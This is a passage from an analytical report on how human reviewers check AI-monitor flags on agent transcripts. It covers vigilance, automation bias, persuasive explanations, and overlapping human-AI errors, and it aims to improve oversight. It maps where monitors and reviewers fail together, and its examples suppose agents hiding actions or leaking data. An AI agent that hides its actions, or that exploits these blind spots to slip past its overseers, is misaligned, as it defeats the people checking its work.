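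A test in which half the cases are harmful can therefore overstate a reviewer's hit rate in a real queue. Suppose the reviewer in the running example took such a test and, because harmful cases were so common, favored neither answer (c = 0). With d′ still at 2.3, the hit rate would be 88% and the false-alarm rate 12%. A manager who applied the 88% to the real queue would expect the reviewer to confirm 70 of the 80 harmful transcripts, but the reviewer actually confirms 60. Precision would also be higher on the test, at 88% compared with about 55% in the queue.

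A balanced test can estimate d′ with fewer cases, but its hit rate is not a forecast of the reviewer's hit rate on the real queue. Testing at the queue's own prevalence, 7.4% in the example, would fix this, but 80 harmful cases would then require about 1,000 harmless ones.

It is less clear how far these results apply to transcripts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but reviewers of AI transcripts seldom get such feedback. Levari and colleagues found the opposite shift in some classification tasks without feedback. As a category became rarer, people expanded it to include more borderline cases. Reviewing a transcript involves both searching a long text and classifying what is found, so a reviewer's criterion could move either way when harm is rare.

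### Long sessions

Reviewers may also do worse as a session goes on. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), research on the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited began with Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in detection, but urging people to pay attention did not. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15 minutes.

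Researchers still dispute whether people become worse at telling signals from noise during a long watch or only more reluctant to report them. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a substantial average loss of discrimination. Critics replied that such losses can be artefacts of very low false-alarm rates. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 75% to 50% during a session, and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, only because the reviewer becomes more reluctant to report. With 50 harmless cases in each half of the session, the evaluator may well see no false alarms in either half and substitute 1% for zero in both. Measured d′ would then drop from 3.0 to 2.3, although true d′ had stayed at about 3.

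Most of this research used signals that vanished if nobody noticed them. A transcript stays on the screen, and Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, an early vigilance researcher, expected no decline in detection for signals that persist. The findings therefore apply more directly to watching an agent work in real time than to reading transcripts afterwards. But attention can also lapse in self-paced work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. A baseline test should last as long as a normal shift, and the evaluator should score its beginning and end separately.

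### How well people find errors in AI output

Recent experiments on code and agent transcripts show low hit rates, even though errors were far more common than in a real queue. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code stating a condition that a program's result must meet. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. Treating wrong assertions as the targets gives a hit rate of 49%, a false-alarm rate of 26% and a d′ of only about 0.6.

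In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers using long transcripts of all its steps and screenshots. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They judged correctly 73% of the time with the standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

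The hit rate was much lower than those accuracy figures. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. Accuracy was higher with the new display only because participants wrongly rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the standard display. A difference of two verdicts is too small to show a real improvement. With the new display, participants' average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

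In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, a bug that passed the automated checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They noticed another four but failed to fix them, so their hit rate for noticing defects was about 45%. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell from these figures whether the programmers were poor at spotting bugs or reluctant to report them. For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects, the programmer rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

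Programmers went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from not checking. But these extra checks produced evidence that could expose the bug in only 35 cases, and the programmer misread it in five of those. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Finding and fixing a bug itself takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, but it suggests that a baseline measured without a time limit could be far too high for a team that works in a hurry.

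Success also rose with expertise. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with success. An organisation should therefore measure its own reviewers, because results from volunteers may not apply to them.

### What developers do when they oversee agents

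Participants in experiments know they are being assessed. To learn about everyday oversight, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They talked most about reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents run, and they mostly skimmed the logs when they looked at them.

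In that review, the developers relied on shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries and file changes for anything odd. When the code used a language or library they didn't know, some trusted the agent. But one developer read and approved every line for serious work, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did.

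Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, and taking them is reasonable for a prototype. But the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the supplied tests, so a developer who stopped at the test results would have missed all of them. The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which made watching the agents seem less necessary.

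Records of code review also suggest that people are giving each change less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use and 36% for AI-assisted changes. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this is weak evidence about how many errors reviewers miss.

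An unaided baseline should measure reviewers working as they normally do. If the test requires them to read every line, it measures a more careful reviewer than the one who will handle the queue.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When nobody knows the right answers, organisations often give the same cases to two reviewers and report how often they agree. High agreement shows that the reviewers apply similar standards, but those standards can be wrong. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, only 8% of participants resolved the silent defect. Two of those participants picked at random would both have failed more than 80% of the time, and a manager who looked only at agreement would have taken this as a good sign.

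Agreement is especially misleading when harmful cases are rare. Two reviewers who dismissed all 1,079 transcripts in the example queue would agree every time and catch no harmful cases. Two reviewers who each had a 75% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and whose errors were unrelated, would agree on only about 88% of the transcripts. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa adjust for the agreement expected by chance, but they still count a shared mistake as agreement.

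Disagreement is more informative. If a case has one right answer and two reviewers disagree about it, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The two reviewers in the example would disagree on about 12% of transcripts, so their average error rate must be at least about 6%. The actual rate is about 6.5%. If they made identical mistakes, they would never disagree, even though their error rate would still be 6.5%.

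## How seeing a flag changes the reviewer's judgement

Two equally able reviewers may give different verdicts on the same transcript if only one of them knows that the monitor flagged it. A flag from a good monitor is evidence of harm, so a sensible reviewer takes it into account. It is hard to tell this reasonable use of the flag from automation bias.

### Following wrong flags and trusting silence

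Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, for example by confirming a harmless transcript because the monitor flagged it. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks something because the monitor gave no warning. The reviewer in the running example confirmed about 50 harmless transcripts, but only those the same reviewer would have dismissed without the flag are commission errors.

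Reviewers behind a gatekeeper can still make omission errors within a transcript, though not about a whole transcript. If the monitor flags a suspicious command early in a long run, a reviewer who checks only that command may miss a data leak near the end.

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right, so deferring to the computer can't have been reasonable in those cases.

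*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviews research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most of the research showed that computerised advice improved clinicians' performance overall, but the advice also introduced new errors. An organisation could therefore find automation bias among its reviewers and still be better off showing them the flags.

*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alarm, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. Neither is an error in itself, and a monitor's accuracy can justify much more of one than the other. In the running example, only 7.4% of the monitor's flags are correct, but 99.98% of the transcripts it leaves unflagged are harmless. A reviewer would be right to check every flag carefully and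 to spend very little time on unflagged transcripts.

### When it is rational to follow a flag

In the running example, the odds that a transcript is harmful are 1 to 999 before the monitor reads it. The monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a flag is 80 times as likely on a harmful transcript as on a harmless one. A flag therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 12.5, a probability of 7.4%.

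The reviewer then reads the transcript. The strength of what they find there is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they would be to find it in a harmful transcript than in a harmless one. To make the best decisions, the reviewer should confirm a transcript as harmful when

likelihood ratio > (odds against harm) × (cost of a false confirmation ÷ cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer needs a likelihood ratio of 999 without the monitor and only about 12.5 after a flag. If a miss is four times as bad as a false confirmation, both thresholds fall to a quarter.

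| What the reviewer knows | Harmful | Harmless | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, a miss costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the monitor | 100 | 99,900 | 999 | 250 |
| The monitor flagged it | 80 | 999 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| The monitor didn't flag it | 20 | 98,901 | 4,945 | 1,236 |

A flag is itself evidence, so a reviewer who confirms a flagged transcript on evidence that would not have been enough without the flag may be reasoning correctly. Reviewers are biased when they require more or less evidence than they should, given whether the transcript was flagged. The rate at which they agree with the monitor can't reveal this bias, because a reviewer who confirms 99% of flags may be doing the job perfectly if 99% of the flags are correct.

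The thresholds also assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the monitor's. Suppose the monitor flagged a transcript because the agent wrote "I should hide this", and the reviewer finds the same sentence. That sentence has already raised the odds from 1:999 to 1:12.5, so counting it again would make the transcript seem more suspicious than it is. The reviewer needs new evidence, such as proof that the agent did hide something, or a good reason to think the monitor misread the sentence.

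### The contingent-criterion model

*A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection* (Robinson and Sorkin, 1985) describes how an operator might use an alarm. In the model, the operator applies a lenient criterion when the alarm sounds and a strict one when it doesn't. The alarm changes how much evidence the operator demands, but not the operator's ability to tell signal from noise (d′).

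With this model, we can calculate what a reviewer loses by giving a flag the wrong weight. In signal detection theory, a reviewer starts to confirm when the likelihood ratio reaches e^(c × d′), which is about 3.1 for the reviewer in the running example. This threshold is too lenient if both mistakes are equally bad, but almost exactly right if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Two other hypothetical reviewers face the four-to-one costs and have the same d′, but hold wrong beliefs about the flag. One ignores it and judges each transcript as though the chance of harm were still 0.1%. The other gives it too much weight, believing that 20% of flags are correct.

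| Belief about flagged transcripts | Threshold | Harmful confirmed | Harmless confirmed | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% are harmful | 250 | 9 | almost none | 284 |
| 7.4% are harmful (correct) | 3.1 | 60 | 50 | 130 |
| 20% are harmful | 1 | 70 | 123 | 163 |

The last column counts each false confirmation as 1 and each missed harmful transcript as 4. Reviewers who give the flag too much weight waste effort on 73 extra false confirmations, while those who ignore it lose 51 of the 60 catches. A manager who worries only about automation bias could make the results worse by training reviewers to disregard the monitor.

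Few organisations could say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false confirmation, but one test for bias doesn't require them to. Changing the relative severity of the two errors should multiply a reviewer's thresholds for flagged and unflagged transcripts by the same factor, so the ratio between the thresholds should depend only on the monitor. In the example, the threshold for unflagged transcripts should be about 396 times the threshold for flagged ones. A larger ratio means that the reviewer gives the monitor too much weight, and a smaller one means too little. The reviewer must judge both kinds of transcript, and the test would need a very large number of them because false alarms are very rare at such a strict criterion.

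The assumption that a flag changes only the reviewer's criterion, and not d′, won't always hold. A flag that points to the relevant passage could raise d′ by helping the reviewer find evidence, but d′ will fall if the reviewer reads less carefully because the monitor has already given an answer.

### Accepting a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct a clearly wrong verdict less when they think it came from an AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The 5 was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and the work deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told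 teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked them for their own grade.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. The AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without the adjustment, the averages differed by 0.2 points. The 22% increase doesn't mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the grade.

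When the 5 was too lenient, the average distance from the fair grade was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for the AI label's effect runs from 0.6 points closer to the fair grade to 0.4 points further away. This result alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

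Most of the error had nothing to do with AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out, and teachers correcting a colleague's harsh grade were still 1.4 points out. Some of that 1.4-point error may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, and some from the teachers' own views about what the work deserved. No group graded the work without seeing the 5, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label but not the effect of seeing an earlier grade.

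Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis of harsh grades, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper also reports that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which is hard to reconcile with the competence explanation. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

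People can also defer to AI verdicts in less obvious cases. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 graduates, students and professionals judged whether research abstracts were relevant to a review. The AI's appraisals consistently biased their decisions, while the journal's prestige had little influence.

### Checking AI answers one by one

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how the design of a review task affects which errors people catch. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors.

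The experiment varied three conditions in a 2×2×2 design, which gave eight groups. Some workers had to type in the right figure when they marked one as wrong, and others did not. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers also had the chance of a bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

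What workers caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

Workers could find the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, which were printed on every screen. Not understanding these rules also led workers to reject correct figures. For one table, the AI's figure was correct for a technical reason, but only 21% of workers marked it correct.

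The experiment can't show how much of the 69% miss rate on conceptual errors was due to automation bias, because every worker saw an AI figure and there was no unaided baseline. People who extracted the figures themselves might have violated the same definitions just as often. The result does show how much a reviewer's hit rate can vary with the kind of case the monitor sends.

Requiring workers to type in the right figure made them less likely to reject the AI's figure. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore seems to have made workers more reluctant to call a figure wrong, without much changing their ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones.

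If a reviewer must write a justification to dismiss a flag but can confirm it with one click, the reviewer will probably confirm more flags, both true and false. If confirming a flag requires an incident report, the reviewer will probably confirm fewer. Either requirement could produce what looks like a change in the reviewers' trust in the monitor.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a meaningful effect. The result for early accuracy is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a few early successes don't make people stop checking. But reviewers who have seen a monitor perform well for a year may behave differently.

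About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so anyone who leaned towards "incorrect" had an advantage. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same leaning would have caused many more mistakes than it prevented, so the result doesn't show that sceptics make better reviewers in general.

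### Giving accurate signals too little weight

Scepticism had the opposite effect on doctors in Denmark. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes an experiment in which 372 primary care physicians each read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative signal, then estimated it again. The signal came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, for one group and from a hypothetical AI tool for the other. The researchers told both groups that the signal detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one.

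Physicians who saw the dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw the AI's prediction changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. Physicians who ignored the AI tended to say they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked.

With the stated accuracy, a positive signal doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, so the negative signal is stronger evidence. The physicians' average response can be worked out for a patient they had thought 50% likely to be infected:

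| Signal | Correct estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Doctors weighed dipstick results almost exactly as probability theory recommends. They also came close with positive AI signals, but gave negative ones about half the weight they deserved. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but had no such rule for the AI. The figures for sensitivity and specificity were not enough to make up for the missing rule.

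These beliefs affected treatment. After a negative signal, physicians in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to drop a plan to prescribe antibiotics. The equivalent in an oversight pipeline would be a reviewer who keeps investigating harmless transcripts after an accurate monitor has cleared them.

The two groups differed in more than the name of the signal, because the AI group also read that the tool used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result. The case descriptions already listed other illnesses and prescriptions, so a careful physician might have given the AI's prediction less weight to avoid counting the same information twice.

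A second stage of the experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Huang and colleagues showed physicians both signals at once, and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians had less evidence than the others, who had two independent signals, so their estimates should have moved by about 7.3 percentage points less, but they moved by almost the same amount. If physicians didn't allow for overlap when a reminder was on the screen, they probably didn't do so unprompted in the first stage.

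A reviewer who sees both a flag and the passage that triggered it can count the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. The reviewer can make this mistake while also giving the monitor's flag too little weight.

Radiologists also gave AI too little weight in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same pattern in that study and in a new experiment where the AI gave its recommendations in words. In both, people moved towards the AI's view but held on to their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate. They gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate, so telling reviewers the monitor's measured precision might help, although the Danish results suggest that the number alone may not be enough.

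The results for Beck's workers and the Danish physicians are compatible. Scepticism helped in the emissions task, where most of the figures were wrong, but it wasted information in the Danish experiment, where the signal was as good as a standard test. An organisation can't tell whether its reviewers trust its monitor too much or too little until it knows how accurate the monitor is on the cases they see.

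### Explanations that persuade

Many monitors give a reason with each flag, partly to help reviewers spot bad flags, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a competition for global health ideas. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

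Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal. Showing evaluators the AI's rationale as well increased agreement further but didn't improve decisions compared with showing the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, neither of which guarantees that a recommendation is right.

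The 2025 version reported that both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening. A 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Here "wrong" means that the AI disagreed with the experts, whose view is also a judgement about unproven ideas.

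The evaluators' readiness to follow rejections fits two results above. Teachers deferred more to an AI's grade when it was harsh, and physicians made better use of AI signals that indicated an infection than of signals that ruled one out. If transcript reviewers respond the same way, they will follow a monitor more readily when it flags a transcript than when it clears one. They would then confirm more false flags and dismiss fewer true ones. But the three tasks are very different, and the physicians' response may have come from a lack of training with the tool.

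Explanations often change how willing people are to follow an AI without improving their ability to tell when it is right. In an experiment reported by ScienceToStartup, written explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions and left accuracy about the same. The more persuasive explanations may even have made people worse at telling the two apart. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a case where explanations reduced reliance instead. When an explanation drew attention to a person's gender, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

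Eye-tracking suggests one reason a flag might change a reviewer's judgement. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI's advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having explanations, but didn't accept significantly more or less of the advice. A reviewer who reads a monitor's summary and skims the transcript may likewise be judging the summary rather than the transcript.

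Citations can mislead people in the same way, even when they are selective about which of an AI's answers they accept. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested a language model called CORA with 46 physicians, whose average diagnostic accuracy improved. They accepted its correct answers more readily than its incorrect ones. But in the 23 cases where a physician had the right answer and thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, the physician switched to the wrong answer 15 times. The sample is small, but these physicians had apparently looked at the evidence and misread it, so telling them to check the sources would not have helped.

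*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* compared full explanations, partial explanations and none, and found that explanations did reduce overreliance. In one of its two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and the fewest with a full one.

The difference may lie in how easily people can check the explanation. Someone who reads "the subject is plural" can check this against the sentence, but someone who reads that a health proposal lacks a convincing plan for growth has no quick way to verify it. This favours monitor explanations that quote the exact step in the transcript and name the rule the agent broke. A fluent account of what the agent was probably trying to do is harder to check and may persuade reviewers more than it should.

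### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

More time and outside sources don't necessarily correct a reviewer's first impression. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this as a problem for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their confidence in each option, saw an answer from GPT-4 and gave their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final judgement. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

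GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. After seeing a wrong answer from GPT-4, participants became more confident in that answer, which was reasonable given what they knew. After researching the question, they became more confident still. Their written comments suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took this as support. One participant concluded that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

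Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if a search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A person who judged that probability correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers while researching them. The rise in confidence is therefore better evidence of bias than a high rate of agreement would be. However, the rise is based on only 12 wrong answers, and the easiest sources to find on those questions may have been misleading.

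The research was of some use, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who received the research suggestions, and they would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

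In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that people lost accuracy by deferring too little to a model. They let 192 people chat with an older model about similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who had only the chat to help them were right 69% of the time, so they must have rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. Another group also read arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

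Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's answer when you don't. It doesn't show that talking to the model did harm, because harder questions probably prompt longer conversations.

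That strategy is rational for someone who wants the most correct answers, and it can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. It is a poor way to oversee a model, because the person checks only what they already know. As models improve, more of their remaining errors will fall outside the reviewer's knowledge, and a reviewer who uses this strategy will accept them.

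## Whether the combination beats the better of the two

People who trust their own judgement on subjects they know and an AI's on other subjects can be more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. To test this, a researcher has to compare the combination with the human alone and with the AI alone, but many experiments omit the comparison with the AI alone.

Augmentation means the human with AI performs better than the human alone, while synergy means the two together perform better than either does alone. A very accurate AI will usually produce augmentation, because people improve just by copying it. For synergy, people must also correct some of its mistakes without overriding too many of its right answers.

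Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points on hotel reviews and 9 points on birds. But people with AI were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone on hotel reviews, and the combination beat the better of the two only on birds. A researcher who hadn't tested the AI alone would have seen the larger gain on hotel reviews and might have recommended keeping people involved there.

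An experiment without an AI-alone arm can't establish synergy, because it doesn't test whether the combination beats the AI alone. It can rule synergy out if people do worse with AI than without it, because the combination then also does worse than the better of human alone and AI alone.

### Two meta-analyses

The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers reporting experiments with generative AI. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people alone scored 60% on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean people with AI scored 65%.

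The combination outperformed humans alone by an average g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The second result uses only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone.

The result is similar to that of the 2024 analysis, which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a g of 0.64 against humans alone and −0.23 against the better of the human and the AI. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the newer one is a real replication. It also held up when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, although the loss shrank to −0.20. Both analyses have a small bias against synergy. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured average was probably lucky,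 which makes the baseline slightly too high.

These averages are a poor guide to how any particular pipeline will perform. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error, was about 93% for augmentation and 94% for synergy. Some combinations must therefore do much better than the average and others much worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the human and the AI did separate parts of the task. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave an explanation, perhaps only because explanations persuaded people to follow a more accurate AI. These exploratory analyses tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others.

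The result also depends on whether the human or the AI is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But part of the difference comes from the definitions. When the human is better, augmentation and synergy are the same, so any help from the AI counts as synergy. The 2026 analysis is less encouraging, since it found that the combination beat humans alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger.

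A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. On a yes-or-no question, overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person needs to be good at finding the 10% of cases it gets wrong.

AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. They considered 15,495 records and included 420 papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A model from a different company also checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full review, and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all the included papers could contain errors, and the two models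 may have made the same mistakes.

### Why overlapping errors limit the gain

A monitor and a reviewer can correct each other only where they make different mistakes. Under the "or" rule, where a flag from either is enough, a monitor that misses 20% of harmful cases and a reviewer who misses 25% together miss only 5% if their errors are independent. If the reviewer misses every case the monitor misses, the pair still misses 20%, the same as the monitor alone.

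Real pairs usually fall between these extremes. The correlation between two sets of errors, written φ ("phi"), is 0 when they are unrelated. For miss rates m₁ and m₂,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

| Overlap between errors | φ | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| Moderate | 0.41 | 12% | 88% |
| Complete | 0.87 | 20% | 80% |

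The moderate value comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The human judgement on each item was the most common answer from three raters, drawn from 416 recruited online. Those answers were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

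If the raters' and the model's errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items. Both were wrong on 22%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time, which is still nearly 13 points better than the model alone. The raters' errors also overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other (φ was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini). On these tasks, a person was therefore a more useful second judge than another AI model of similar accuracy.

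The running example has a similar overlap. The monitor misses 20 of the 100 harmful transcripts, and the reviewer would miss 35 if they judged all 100. Both would miss the same 15, which gives a φ of 0.42. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect them to share 7 misses.

AI assistance can increase the overlap. Shi and colleagues had some raters choose from up to three answers that Sonnet suggested, shown in random order with a short rationale for each. Others worked through a task that Gemini had split into smaller parts, with most of the answers already filled in.

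| Raters' accuracy | Unaided | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's suggestions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
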